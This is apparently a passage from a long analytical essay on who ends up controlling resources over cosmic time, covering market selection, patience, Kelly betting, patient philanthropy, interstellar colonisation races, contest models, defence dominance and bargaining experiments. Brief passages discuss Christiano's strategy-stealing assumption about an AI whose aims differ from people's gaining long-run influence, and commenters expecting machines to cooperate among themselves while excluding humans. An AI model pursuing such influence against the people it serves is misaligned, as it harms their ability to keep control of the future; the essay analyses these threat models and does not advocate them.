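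This explains a disagreement in the literature on market selection, the idea that trade gradually moves wealth towards certain kinds of investor. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, study economies with complete markets, in which people can trade claims on consumption at any date and in any circumstances. Total resources in their model have an upper bound, and they find that survival depends only on patience and on the accuracy of people's beliefs. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studies an economy whose output grows and finds that curvature matters as well. Blume and Easley (2008) accept this in a survey, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, and add growth and curvature to their own formula for who survives. The effect depends on how willing each holder is to trade consumption now for consumption later. They warn against describing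 it as an effect of risk aversion, because it would appear even if nothing were uncertain.

The two strands also define losing differently. In Blume and Easley's survey, a trader "vanishes" when its consumption falls to zero. Muraviev says an investor dies out when its share of total consumption falls to zero, and *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) uses the same definition. The two definitions are equivalent when resources are bounded, but not in a growing economy. In the example with 2% growth, the return settles at 6%, so the patient holder's spending rises by 1.25% a year indefinitely while its share halves every 92 years. By the second definition it dies out, although it gets richer every year and moves ever closer to its ceiling.

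### Beliefs, and comparison with others

Wrong beliefs have the same effect as impatience. Blume and Easley use relative entropy to measure how far a trader's beliefs are from the truth, and subtract it from the trader's patience. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a trader thinks it is fair. The penalty is about 0.02 per toss, as if the trader were two percentage points more impatient than everyone else. In their simplest example, where all traders have logarithmic values and equal patience, the traders' shares of wealth change exactly as a statistician's confidence in rival theories does. If two traders start with equal wealth, then after 100 tosses with 60 heads, the one who thought the coin was fair has 12% of the total and the one who knew the true odds has 88%.

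*Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) gives a counterexample to a theorem by Blume and Easley on when a trader's wealth share must vanish if traders learn and differ in patience. For the simple case with fixed beliefs, the survey gives an elementary proof using the law of large numbers.

Mistaken beliefs take a long time to ruin an investor. Yan calls selection against them excessively slow, and a formula in Majumdar (2026), *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs*, shows why. Two investors might have the same patience and the same γ of 4, in an economy whose growth has a yearly volatility of 3%. If one overestimates growth by half a percentage point every year, that investor's consumption relative to the other's halves only about every 200 years. At γ = 1 it would halve every 50 years, because investors with a lower γ bet more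 heavily on their mistaken beliefs.

A modest difference in curvature can outweigh such an error. The half-point mistake adds 1.4 points to the score that decides survival, but in an economy that grows by 2% a year, a γ that is lower by one subtracts two points. Yan finds that an investor whose beliefs are persistently and substantially wrong can dominate the market if preferences differ even slightly. Majumdar also cites Borovička's 2020 work, in which the less accurate investor can win even when both have the same preferences, if people's dislike of risk is separate from their willingness to move consumption through time.

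People with satiable wants can save like people with insatiable wants if their idea of enough keeps rising with other people's wealth. Muraviev studies investors who compare their consumption with an average of the economy's past output, where β measures the strength of this habit. The comparison changes their effective curvature from γ to γ + (1 − γ)β. With γ = 4 and β = 1, the effective curvature is 1, so the investor competes in a growing economy just as a logarithmic investor would. At β = 1.2 it is 0.4, and the investor outcompetes the logarithmic one.

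These theorems exclude some satiable and some insatiable values. Blume and Easley assume that more consumption is always better, which rules out hard satiation. They also assume that the marginal value of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, which rules out both linear values and gradual satiation. This second assumption ensures that no trader ever agrees to end up with nothing. The curve with γ = 4 meets both conditions, so the theorems can cover values with a ceiling as long as their holders never reach it. Values that flatten ever faster can also weaken selection on beliefs. Kogan and colleagues show that when everyone shares a curve whose γ rises without limit, and total resources are unbounded, people with worse forecasts can keep a substantial share indefinitely. Even a large disagreement then moves little consumption from one person to another.

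These results also depend on complete markets. Blume and Easley give examples of incomplete markets in which optimists bid asset prices up so far that well-informed traders prefer to spend their money now rather than save it, which eventually ruins them. Nobody can yet buy or sell reliable claims on other galaxies, so the results for complete markets describe an orderly future rather than the present.

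### A finite universe at limited speed

The cosmic endowment is finite, which suggests the bounded model, but reaching all of it would take billions of years. A civilisation limited by the speed of light can't grow exponentially for long. Its growth comes in spurts at first, as its probes fill the solar system and then the Milky Way, and eventually stops. In between, once the expansion is large enough for galaxies to be spread evenly, Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that the volume the probes have reached grows at a rate proportional to the square of the time since launch.

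If the volume grows with the cube of time, its proportional growth rate t years after launch is 3/t. After 100 million years, that is three parts in 100 million a year. The difference between γ = 4 and γ = 1 then has no more effect than a difference in impatience of 0.000009% a year. Curvature therefore has most of its effect early on, when growth is fast.

The total effect is also limited. Suppose a small holder with γ = 4 lives in an economy dominated by logarithmic holders, and all are equally patient and well informed. The small holder's spending grows at a quarter of the economy's rate, so if the economy grows by a factor G, the holder's spending grows by the fourth root of G, however long that takes. If the economy expands from one star system to 10^22, the holder's share falls by a factor of about 3 × 10^16. This is the most lopsided division in any of these models, but the holder's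 spending still grows about 316,000-fold, which leaves only about 3 × 10^-17 of the original gap between its utility and the maximum.

Impatience has no such limit. Someone who discounts the future by one part in a million a year gives an event a billion years away 1/e^1000 of the weight that someone who doesn't discount would give it. They will sell distant claims to a more patient holder for almost nothing. Even with γ = 4, their spending after a billion years would be smaller than a perfectly patient holder's by a factor of about 10^109. Once growth has stopped, this is the bounded case, so the impatient holder loses almost everything in absolute terms as well.

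Impatience alone does not stop an agent from expanding, though. Bostrom considers an agent that discounts the future exponentially while its resources grow only polynomially. This agent would never stop sending out probes, because it discounts the resources spent on a probe launched 100 million years from now as much as it discounts what the probe would find. Impatient agents end up with a smaller share because they sell or use up what they have.

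Over cosmic time, patience matters far more than whether someone's values are satiable, and people with satiable values can be as patient as anyone else. A person who wants only comfort in their own lifetime will sell distant claims without regretting it. People who care about the far future but discount it slightly are the worst placed, because they may sell to more patient holders what their successors would need.

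### Betting everything

The growth of wealth depends on how much a holder risks as well as how much it saves, and a linear value is a serious handicap in deciding how much to risk. Suppose a holder can repeatedly bet any part of its wealth at even odds, with a 60% chance of winning each time. Staking everything raises expected wealth by 20% a round, more than any smaller stake, so a linear holder stakes everything every time. After 20 rounds its expected wealth is 38 times what it started with, but it has nothing unless it won every bet. The chance of winning all 20 is about one in 27,000, and the holder would then have about a million times its original wealth.

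The Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956, is to stake the fraction f of wealth that gives the highest average growth rate. Here that rate is 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f), which is highest at f = 0.2. A Kelly bettor therefore stakes a fifth of its wealth each round. Its wealth grows by about 2% a round on average, and it cannot go bankrupt. The holder of a logarithmic value would choose the same stakes. The table gives the stakes that holders of other values would choose, and their typical results when they win 60 bets out of 100.

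| Value | Stake per round | Growth per round | Typical wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% | – | Nothing |
| Square root | 38% | 0.1% | 1.1 times |
| Logarithmic | 20% | 2.0% | 7.5 times |
| With a ceiling, γ = 4 | 5% | 0.9% | 2.4 times |
| Hard satiation, need already met with nothing to spare | 0% | 0% | 1 time |

The satiable holder with γ = 4 outgrows the insatiable holder with the square root value, who bets too much. Blume and Easley report that markets select the rule for saving and betting with the highest expected growth of wealth share, if only one trader uses it. Someone with a logarithmic value, correct beliefs and a saving rate at least as high as anyone else's follows such a rule, so selection favours very patient logarithmic bettors. Rational people with other values can lose to people who behave irrationally.

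A linear holder could follow the Kelly rule but wouldn't want to, because it would expect to do worse by its own values. Over 20 rounds, it would give up an expected 38-fold gain for an expected 2.2-fold one. Better planning therefore can't remove the disadvantage of linear values as long as favourable all-or-nothing bets remain available.

The argument is weaker if there are many linear holders and their bets are independent. Suppose a million of them start with one unit each. After 27 rounds, on average one is left, with about 134 million units, so the group's total wealth has grown more than a hundredfold. The wealth of a million Kelly bettors would have grown less than threefold. Bradford De Long and three colleagues made a similar point in 1991, arguing that badly informed traders could prosper as a group even while each one's share was likely to fall. Blume and Easley reply that this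 holds only with infinitely many traders, and that any finite group eventually disappears. The linear bettors would eventually disappear too, since the last of them will probably be ruined within a round or two. But a finite universe also limits the number of rounds. A linear holder with 1% of the endowment has a 4.7% chance of winning six times in a row, which would leave it with 64%. It then can't double again, because it can stake at most the 36% that others still own. If many linear holders bet independently and the bets run out early, one of them may well end up with most of the universe.

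Having many holders doesn't protect anyone if all their fortunes depend on the same event. Suppose a technology has a 60% chance of doubling everything of value in the world and a 40% chance of destroying all of it. Someone with a linear value for the world as a whole should use it, and should use it again each time it works. The world has about a 1 in 27,000 chance of surviving 20 uses. Someone with a satiable value that the present world already fulfils would gain nothing from the first use and have a 40% chance of losing everything. Secure property protects that person only if the law also forbids others to gamble with what they don't own.

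### Funds built to grow

If patience is an advantage, people who care about the far future might do best to save now and act later. The economist Robin Hanson predicted in a 2018 essay, *Long Views Are Coming*, that competition would eventually give control of the future to those who plan for the very long term, although hardly anyone does so today. The economist Philip Trammell has applied the idea to charity. The interview *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020) discusses his case for letting donations grow so that later generations can spend larger sums with better knowledge. Trammell thinks the likely benefits outweigh risks such as financial loss or a change in the values of whoever inherits the fund.

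Trammell's (2021) *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* models donors who fund the same public good but differ in patience. In the simplest settings, patient donors spend nothing early on and impatient donors spend nothing later. An earlier version of the paper adds that patient donors often invest all their money for long periods. Impatient donors also gain an advantage by going first, because they can spend their money on the present and leave the future to others. This arrangement suits a satiable value whose needs come early, because its holders can pay for what they want now while patient donors who share some of their aims provide for later centuries.

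Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines immediately giving $10 billion to poor people, who invest it in a global share index and earn 7% a year. After a century it would be worth about $8.7 trillion, as much as a patient donor could have accumulated for the recipients' descendants. So waiting gains the donor nothing if the recipients would invest the money, and overrides their judgement about their own needs if they would rather spend it. This is a strong objection to saving on behalf of living people who could save for themselves, but a weak one to saving for aims that no amount of money can yet buy, such as settling distant galaxies.

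Even a successful fund would need centuries to dominate the economy. One that starts with $1 billion and grows two percentage points a year faster than world wealth, currently about $400 trillion, would need about 650 years to match it. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* mentions a fund that the charity Founders Pledge runs for this purpose, and setting up one's own trust, but cautions that both carry risks.

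Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend at 5% to young married tradesmen. He calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 in a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another hundred years, after which he expected each fund to hold £4,061,000, or about $18 million at the exchange rate of his day. In 1990, Boston had a little under $5 million and Philadelphia a little over $2 million. Some borrowers had failed to repay, and fewer tradesmen wanted such loans once apprenticeship declined. Both funds then ended because Franklin had instructed that they stop after 200 years.

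When the English merchant Peter Thellusson died in 1797, he left most of his fortune, around £600,000, in a trust that would reinvest all its income until the last of his sons, grandsons and great-grandchildren then living had died. His descendants at that time would inherit the result. The family challenged the will and lost, finally in the House of Lords in 1805. The last of the nine people whose lives set the trust's term died in 1856. At 5% a year, the fund should by then have reached nearly £11 million, but lawsuits and poor management had consumed so much of the income that the heirs divided little more than the original sum.

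English law had dealt much earlier with owners who never die. Medieval monasteries received land but seldom sold it, and had no heirs whose inheritance the Crown could tax. The Statute of Mortmain ("dead hand") of 1279 forbade gifts of land to religious houses, though kings later sold licences that permitted them. An act of 1736 restricted gifts of land to charities, especially by people close to death, and Parliament abolished the last of these rules only in 1960. Henry VIII had confiscated the monasteries' land centuries earlier.

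Thellusson's will led to a more direct limit. The Accumulations Act of 1800 generally allowed a new trust to reinvest its income only during the founder's lifetime, for 21 years after the founder's death, or until a child came of age. Parliament passed the act three years after Thellusson's death because calculations of how large his fund might become persuaded members, although it had hardly begun to grow and had harmed nobody outside his family. In 2009 Parliament lifted the restriction for most English trusts but kept a limit, usually 21 years, for charities.

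## Contests for unclaimed and weakly defended resources

Nobody owns the distant stars, so courts have no property rights in them to protect. If no authority can allot the stars or punish people for taking them, each star goes to whoever arrives first, and may later go to whoever fights hardest for it.

### The race to arrive first

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models a race for unclaimed resources in space. Colonists travel in craft called "seeds" between "oases", which might be stars. A seed that lands on an empty oasis takes it, builds an economy there and launches seeds of its own. Colonists differ in what they want, and nobody can coordinate them, because an enforcer can hardly catch a seed that left earlier at close to the speed of light.

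The race depends on how many new colonies each colony founds:

G = R/(C × A)

Here R is the amount of resources an oasis can put into seeds, C is the amount needed to build one seed, and A is the number of seeds that must leave for one to arrive. Suppose an oasis can build a million seeds and one in a thousand survives, so that G is 1,000. Its colonists could launch sooner, or fly faster or farther between stops, and lose many more seeds without dying out. Any group that does this pulls ahead, and its descendants become the new frontier. The process ends when G falls to 1, which means that on average only one seed in the million survives and the leaders can't gain more speed without dying out.

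With losses this heavy, colonists will spend far more resources on a tougher seed. If one plain seed in a trillion survives the trip, halving the risk per light year raises the survival rate to one in a million, so the tougher seed is worth making even if it takes up to a million times the resources.

The leaders on Hanson's frontier therefore put nearly all their resources into speed. Anyone who uses resources for something else falls behind, whether or not their wants have a limit. Someone with a linear value who fills each star system with happy lives on arrival falls behind just as surely as someone who stops after one star.

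The waste depends on many short hops, which give selection many generations to work. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, considers long flights with few stops and finds that a very fast expansion uses only a tiny part of the resources it can reach as fuel. A civilisation that makes 27% of its matter into probes and converts the rest into energy can launch them at 96% of the speed of light. Dust and radiation in space make it hard to go much faster. But if both sides in a race have reached the speed limit, each extra probe is another chance to win, and rivals could put any amount of resources into them.

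If two groups start together, can see each other's plans, and send probes below the speed limit, the richer group wins every destination because it can put more energy into the same probes. At 96% of light speed, a group with 1% less energy for its probes would arrive about 600,000 years after its rival over a distance of a billion light years, ignoring the expansion of space. A group that spends 1% of its energy on its own needs before the race could therefore lose every distant destination.

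A poorer group can still win by investing first. In Sandberg's example, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources flies straight to a target 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group would need 361 years to fly there directly, but it arrives after 214 years if it first gathers resources from nearby stars. The richer group could prevent this by claiming the nearby stars itself.

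### What the frontier leaves behind

Most of the settled universe eventually lies far behind the frontier, so the colonists who lead the expansion won't necessarily end up owning it. In Hanson's 1998 model, colonists who fall behind hurry to catch up, and few stay anywhere for long. They use up the resources that support fast growth and leave the rest, including some oases that nobody ever settles.

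Hanson's later book chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, compares such a region to a forest after a wildfire that has burned the kindling and left the tree trunks. But the region fills with life if colonists leave a few settlers behind, even at rare oases, because those settlers can develop what remains and spread to deserted oases nearby. The race selects only weakly against leaving settlers, because doing so takes a tiny fraction of the resources of colonies that have already fallen out of the race.

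A group's eventual territory then depends on its share of the frontier multiplied by the fraction of its oases where it leaves settlers. Suppose one group makes up 90% of the frontier and leaves settlers at 1% of its oases, while another makes up 10% and leaves settlers at 50%. If both groups' settlers then spread equally fast, the second group ends up with about 85% of the region. Hanson thinks the choice of who stays could be fairly arbitrary, since the race has so little influence on it. He sees at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now.

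People with satiable values have good reason to stay where they are, so this stage suits them better than the race does. They won't necessarily get a large share, because a settler who wants one star may leave the neighbouring ones to others.

### Copying the fastest strategy

A group could also race like its rivals and pursue its own aims afterwards. Christiano (2019) named this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, which compares people with an AI whose aims differ from theirs. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much influence. The influence must be flexible, meaning its owners can later use it for whatever they want.

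Under this assumption, satiable values alone need not slow anyone's expansion. Someone who wants one galaxy can send probes as fast as someone who wants them all, then use one and trade, give away or ignore the rest. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes groups that compete hard until they are safe and only then live by their values. Assadi credits Carl Shulman with the first such argument he knows of, from 2012.

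Instructions for what to do after the race would add very little to a probe's mass. To see how much a small delay matters, suppose two groups start ten light years apart and spread in all directions at constant speeds, and whoever reaches a place first keeps it. If one group is faster by a small fraction δ, the slower one gets a ball of space with a radius of about 10/(2δ) light years, or as much of that ball as lies within reach. With the limit of reach at 16.5 billion light years, the results are:

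| Speed disadvantage | What the slower group gets |
|---|---|
| 1% | A ball about 500 light years in radius, with roughly two million stars |
| 3 parts in 10 billion | About 31% of everything within reach |
| 1 part in a trillion | Almost half |

The groups' finite reach protects the slightly slower one, because in an endless universe the faster one would eventually surround it and take nearly everything. A group with a 1% disadvantage gets a share close to zero, which is enough if it needs only a few stars but not if it needs a whole galaxy.

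People may not copy a strategy even when they can. In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected that people may not understand a complex strategy well enough to copy it. He also worried about people who care too little about the long term now and would regret it on reflection. Christiano had argued that this would give their rivals only a one-time advantage, but Dai replied that even one such setback could lose much of the universe's potential value. Christiano was more worried about people handing resources to an AI with other aims than about people opting out of the competition.

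Someone with a satiable value who already has enough has little reason to compete for more resources, unless they hope to trade the surplus or need it for protection.

### Expansion for its own sake

The strategy-stealing assumption works best when all competitors want resources in order to use them. It can fail against "locust-like" values, whose holders want only to expand and consume as fast as possible. Suppose that burning a whole galaxy would speed up the trip to the next one by 1%. A locust would burn it, but a holder of a linear value who wants to fill galaxies with happy people or paperclips would be destroying the resources they were competing for.

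Linear values are insatiable too, but their holders would agree to avoid waste. If two equally matched linear parties each take half of the universe and burn 30% of their share in the race, each is left with 35% of the universe. Both would prefer a reliable agreement to divide everything equally without racing. A locust would reject this agreement because it counts the burning as a gain. It might still accept a border if it cares about how much it consumes, since a border could save it from losing territory in a war. If it cares only about spreading as fast as possible, nobody has anything to offer it in return for stopping.

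Locusts may never exist. The claim that good strategies can match those of every conceivable rival is a strong one, and a few strange exceptions to it matter only if somebody creates them or competition produces them. Competition could gradually produce them by favouring colonists who come to enjoy growth for its own sake. Guive Assadi suggests in a Hear This Idea interview, *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, that those who mostly want to copy themselves might make up a growing fraction of the colonising wave. Digital colonists could resist this drift by comparing copies of their instructions and correcting errors.

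The assumption can fail in other ways:

- A group may refuse to lie, steal or break promises when its rivals do all three.
- The most competitive methods may cause suffering that one side minds and the other doesn't.
- One side may have to protect fragile human bodies.
- One side may spend resources on keeping its successors loyal to its values, while its rival doesn't care what its successors want.
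- Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others.
- People who stop to reflect may lose to people who rush ahead, even if those who rush are making a mistake by their own standards.

Satiation causes none of these handicaps. A linear value that requires biological humans has the same weakness as a satiable value that requires them. But many satiable aims concern particular people and places, and their holders cannot move Earth out of an attacker's reach.

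The most direct remedy is to stop anyone from creating locusts or letting them leave. Hanson's later chapter suggests a deadline for this. While the economy around Earth is still growing quickly, later and richer expeditions can overrun colonists who break the rules. Once growth slows and enough fast colonists have left, nobody can catch them. An authority strong enough to enforce such a ban would itself be dangerous, and Assadi warns that a world government could turn into a lasting tyranny.

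### How hard each side will fight

When two parties want the same galaxy, the result depends partly on how much each is willing to spend. Suppose each party's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, as in a contest model named after the economist Gordon Tullock. Party 1 values the prize at V₁ and spends x₁, so it maximises V₁x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁. Party 2 does the same with V₂ and x₂. At the best choice for each, one more unit of effort brings exactly one more unit of expected gain:

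V₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1 and V₂x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1.

Dividing one equation by the other gives x₁/x₂ = V₁/V₂, so party 1 wins with probability V₁/(V₁ + V₂).

Each V is the most effort a party would put into winning the prize. If a linear party values any galaxy at 1 unit of effort, a satiable party might value the galaxy it needs at 9 units but one it doesn't need at only 0.001.

| Contest over one galaxy | V₁ | V₂ | Party 1's chance | Total effort |
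|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiable party against linear party, galaxy not needed | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| Satiable party against linear party, galaxy needed | 9 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| Two linear parties | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |

The linear party spends almost no effort to get the galaxy the other side doesn't need. It will probably fail to get the one the other side needs, though the two sides together spend nearly a galaxy's worth of effort fighting over it. When two linear parties fight each other, they waste half of what they are fighting over, which gives them another reason to make a deal.

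A party's stake depends on how much it values the resources it would use to fight, as well as how much it values the prize. Suppose someone has a strong satiable want and a weak linear one, already has everything they need, and fights using spare galaxies. They value those galaxies just as little as they value the prize, so V₁ is 1 and they fight as hard as a linear party. Their stake is close to zero only if they have no linear want, or if fighting endangers something they need.

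Spare galaxies are also useful for defence, because a party with hard satiation loses nothing by committing all of them to protect the one it needs. If the defender has visibly committed x₁, the attacker's best effort is √(V₂x₁) − x₁, which falls to zero when x₁ reaches V₂. A linear attacker who would gain one galaxy therefore does not attack once the defender commits one galaxy's worth of effort. If a unit of defence counts k times as much as a unit of attack, 1/k of a galaxy is enough. Against this kind of attacker, a party that needs s galaxies is safe with s(1 + 1/k), however rich the attacker is.

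The model assumes that each side can make as much effort as it wants, which a poor defender cannot. It also covers only one fight, and a defender with a 90% chance of winning each fight has only a 35% chance of surviving ten attacks. Finally, it assumes that fighting does not damage the prize. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) studies an invasion in which the side that makes the greater effort always wins and the attacker's effort damages the territory. If each unit of resources the attacker uses also destroys one unit of the territory's value, an attacker that uses more than half of the territory's original value ends up worse off, even if it wins.

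Defenders can add to the damage by destroying what they hold. Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably seize settled matter, because its owner could convert it to energy and let it disperse before an invader gained anything. That threat would not deter an invader who wanted something other than resources. Carrying it out would also be painful for a defender who needs exactly one galaxy, since it would destroy what they were defending. To make the threat credible, they would have to convince the attacker that they expected to lose the galaxy anyway.

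Satiation can also reduce the number of attackers. Assadi quotes Ben Garfinkel's argument that prosperity raises the rewards of robbing a neighbour but also makes people more content with what they have. Garfinkel thinks people become satiated quickly enough for the second effect to outweigh the first. Assadi points out that this is true of present human psychology and could change.

### Whether defence is cheap

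A small holding is much easier to keep under defence dominance, where holding resources takes much less effort than capturing them. Hanson assumes a version of this in his frontier models. In his 1998 paper, he ignores differences in the effort needed to defend oases, and in his later chapter he assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with far less effort than an invasion would take. His conclusion that early settlers decide who owns the regions behind the frontier depends on this assumption.

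Distance is the main argument for defence dominance. An attacker must carry everything across light years of space, while the defender has a whole star system to draw on and time to prepare. One online commenter who made this argument estimated about an 80% chance that defence dominates in most respects. On that view, ignoring locusts altogether would lose perhaps 20% of the future's expected value. The estimate is an informal judgement, and no one has observed an interstellar war that could test it.

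The spread of farming is a partial parallel. Farmers could feed more people per acre than hunter-gatherers and gradually drove them from the continents' good land. Assadi notes that the people of remote islands such as the Andamans kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. This protected them only until others built better ships. The expansion of space could provide a more lasting barrier, since it will put separate groups of galaxies beyond each other's reach in tens of billions of years, but anyone relying on it would have to hold out until then.

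There are also serious reasons to doubt that defence would dominate. The most efficient giant structures, such as shells of solar collectors around a star, might be too unwieldy to dodge incoming projectiles, so their owners might have to choose between safety and efficiency. Hanson allows that long-range weapons might destroy an oasis, using few resources, without capturing it. This would be useless to a linear party looking for matter, but disastrous for whoever needed the oasis. Some physicists think empty space could collapse into a lower-energy state, in a reaction that would spread across any border at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. The commenter who favoured defence dominance put the chance that someone could set this off deliberately at around 40%.

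*MAD with Aliens?* (2013), a paper on deterrence between civilisations, assumes that no defence works every time. But an attacker cannot be sure of destroying everything, because habitats in the outer reaches of a star system might survive, or ships might have left before the attack. The survivors could then retaliate. People with satiable values can also protect what they want by spreading out, if their aims can be met in more than one place. If each of ten flourishing colonies has an independent 10% chance of destruction, the chance of losing all ten is one in ten billion. Extra colonies don't help someone who wants Earth itself to survive, or anyone facing a single enemy who can attack all ten at once.

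### The smallest safe holding

An attacker who only wants more galaxies won't use up two to gain one, but a locust might, as might a ruler who enjoys conquest or fears a future rival. Making an attack unprofitable may not deter these attackers, so the defender has to match what they can send.

Let d be the share of all resources that the holder devotes to defence, and suppose a hostile party controls almost everything else. The attacker can bring a fraction φ of its resources to the fight, and each unit counts k times as much in defence. The defender is as strong as the attacker when kd = φ(1 − d), so

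d = φ/(k + φ).

This rule simply adds up each side's strength. In *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024), a simulation of rival civilisations, battles follow Lanchester's equations instead, in which each army shrinks at a rate proportional to the size of the other:

dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR.

Here R and G are the sizes of the two armies, and r and g measure how effectively each soldier fights. The quantity rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle, so the army of size R wins if rR² is greater than gG². This favours the larger army, because size is squared and effectiveness is not. An army whose soldiers are k times as effective can match an enemy only √k times its size, and the formula becomes d = φ/(√k + φ).

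The table gives the results for someone who needs one galaxy out of 20 billion.

| Advantage of defence (k) | Fraction of the attacker's resources that can arrive (φ) | Galaxies needed for defence, simple addition | Galaxies needed for defence, Lanchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| 1,000 | All | 20 million | 610 million |
| 1,000 | One millionth | 20 | 630 |
| 1,000,000 | One millionth | 0.02 | 20 |

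In the second row's case, a person who wanted a single galaxy would have to hold millions of galaxies to defend it. If greater strength improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it, safety requires even more. With k at 1,000 and the attacker's full strength present, a defender needs 9% of the universe for a 99% chance of survival.

Distance can greatly reduce these figures because it limits how much can arrive and when. Under Lanchester's equations, if an attack comes in a hundred equal waves, the defender needs only a tenth of the force it would need against a single combined attack. An attacker with billions of years to prepare might be able to coordinate its forces to arrive together.

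The holding needed for safety also rises as the attacker grows. With k at 1,000 and nothing lost to distance, simple addition puts it at about 1,000 galaxies when the rival has a million, and 20 million when the rival has nearly everything. Someone who stops expanding at 1,000 galaxies may therefore be safe at first but defenceless later. This gives people with satiable values a strong reason to keep expanding after they have all they want, or to settle borders while their rivals are still small.

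Large defences can give others a reason to attack. *MAD with Aliens?* supposes that only those with reason to fear a civilisation's present or future strength have reason to destroy it. A neighbour who wants one galaxy and visibly stops there is less frightening than one who stockpiles weapons in a thousand. But the paper also notes that civilisations so far apart can hardly check each other's promises without a visit, so even a sincere promise to stop may not reassure anyone.

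Alliances can make up for small holdings. Beren Millidge, in a December 2025 talk on worlds with many competing AIs, argued that competition tends to produce cooperation, because a group that works together beats individuals who fight one another. He stressed that an agent more powerful than any single rival can still be weaker than all its rivals combined. Plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single kind has taken over, partly because when one kind succeeds, others that evolve to counter it gain an advantage. Millidge thinks affection, fairness and anger at cheats may have evolved because they help groups cooperate, and that AIs under similar pressures might develop recognisable versions of them.

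His conditions for this include roughly equal power, gains from working together, repeated dealings, good memories and easy communication. Neighbours in a long-settled region might meet these conditions, but colonists at the frontier mostly would not, because they move apart at nearly the speed of light. Commenters on the talk also doubted that such alliances would include the weak. One objected that machines might trust and help each other without doing the same for humans, and another expected humans to be dead before the interesting cooperation began. The owner of a single galaxy could add almost nothing to an alliance's strength, so it would have to rely on stronger members who also wanted a rule against seizing settled galaxies.

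## Experiments on bargaining and surveys of how much people want

The bargaining models assume that each party cares only about its own results, and the share each receives depends on how its value curve bends. Economists have tested these models since the 1970s by having people divide small sums of money. Psychologists have separately asked people how much they would like to have, and the answers are evidence about whether people's value curves flatten.

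### Equal shares and equal results

In a 1975 experiment, Nydegger and Owen had 30 pairs of undergraduates bargain face to face. Ten pairs had a dollar to divide, with nothing for either player if they failed to agree, and all ten split it equally. Another ten pairs did the same, except that one player could receive at most 60 cents, which in effect made that player a party with hard satiation at 60% of the stock. All ten of these pairs also split the dollar equally. This matches the Nash solution, which gives the capped player 50 cents because the cap is above half the dollar, whereas the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives that player 37.5 cents.

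This counts against the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution but only weakly supports the Nash solution, since people who halve everything out of habit would have done the same. A cap of 40 cents would have been a better test, because the Nash solution would give the capped player 40 cents and the other 60, whereas halving would waste ten cents.

The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, each worth one cent to one player and two cents to the other. The Nash solution does not depend on the units used to measure each player's gains, so it gives each player 30 chips. But all ten pairs gave 40 chips to the player with the one-cent chips and 20 to the other, so that both earned 40 cents. Roth and Malouf (1982) review these results in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* and note their assumption that each extra cent is worth the same to everyone.

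Roth and Malouf's own 1979 experiment avoids that assumption. Players bargained over lottery tickets, and a player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning a fixed prize. Because each player would win either the prize or nothing, 40% of the tickets was worth exactly 40% of the full set, whatever the player's attitude to risk. Each player played four games by computer against different opponents. In 11 pairs both players knew both prizes, and in 8 pairs each knew only their own. The table gives the first player's average percentage of the tickets minus the second player's.

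| Prizes (first player, second player) | Cap on second player's tickets | Gap when both know both prizes | Gap when each knows only their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, $1 | None | 0 points | 0 points |
| $1, $1 | 60% | 1.9 points | −1.3 points |
| $1.25, $3.75 | None | 34.6 points | −2.5 points |
| $1.25, $3.75 | 60% | 21.6 points | 2.5 points |

The Nash solution predicts a gap of zero in every game. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution predicts a gap of 25 points in the second game, but this again did not appear. But in the third game, when players knew that their prizes differed, the player with the smaller prize got about two thirds of the tickets, while equal expected winnings would have required three quarters. Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, explains that this average combines two clusters, with some pairs dividing the tickets equally and others equalising the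 expected winnings.

Equalising satisfaction and equalising shares would divide the universe very differently. Suppose one party needs only 1% of the stock to be fully satisfied, and the other's satisfaction rises linearly with its share. Equal satisfaction is then the Kalai–Smorodinsky division, which gives the first party slightly less than 1%, while equal shares would give it fifty times what it needs. We therefore can't tell from the laboratory evidence which division a sense of equality would lead to until we know what the parties would try to equalise.

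*Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) describes a 1981 experiment that makes equal satisfaction look less likely. Prizes came in chips, and the cash value of a chip could differ between players. Players who knew how many chips their opponent could win, but not what those chips were worth, divided the tickets about equally. They moved away from equal shares only when they had information about money. Satisfaction as a percentage of one's own maximum is more like the chips than the money, because it is an invented unit that people don't ordinarily use to compare one another. Parties without a familiar common measure might halve the galaxies and then trade.

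### When talks fail

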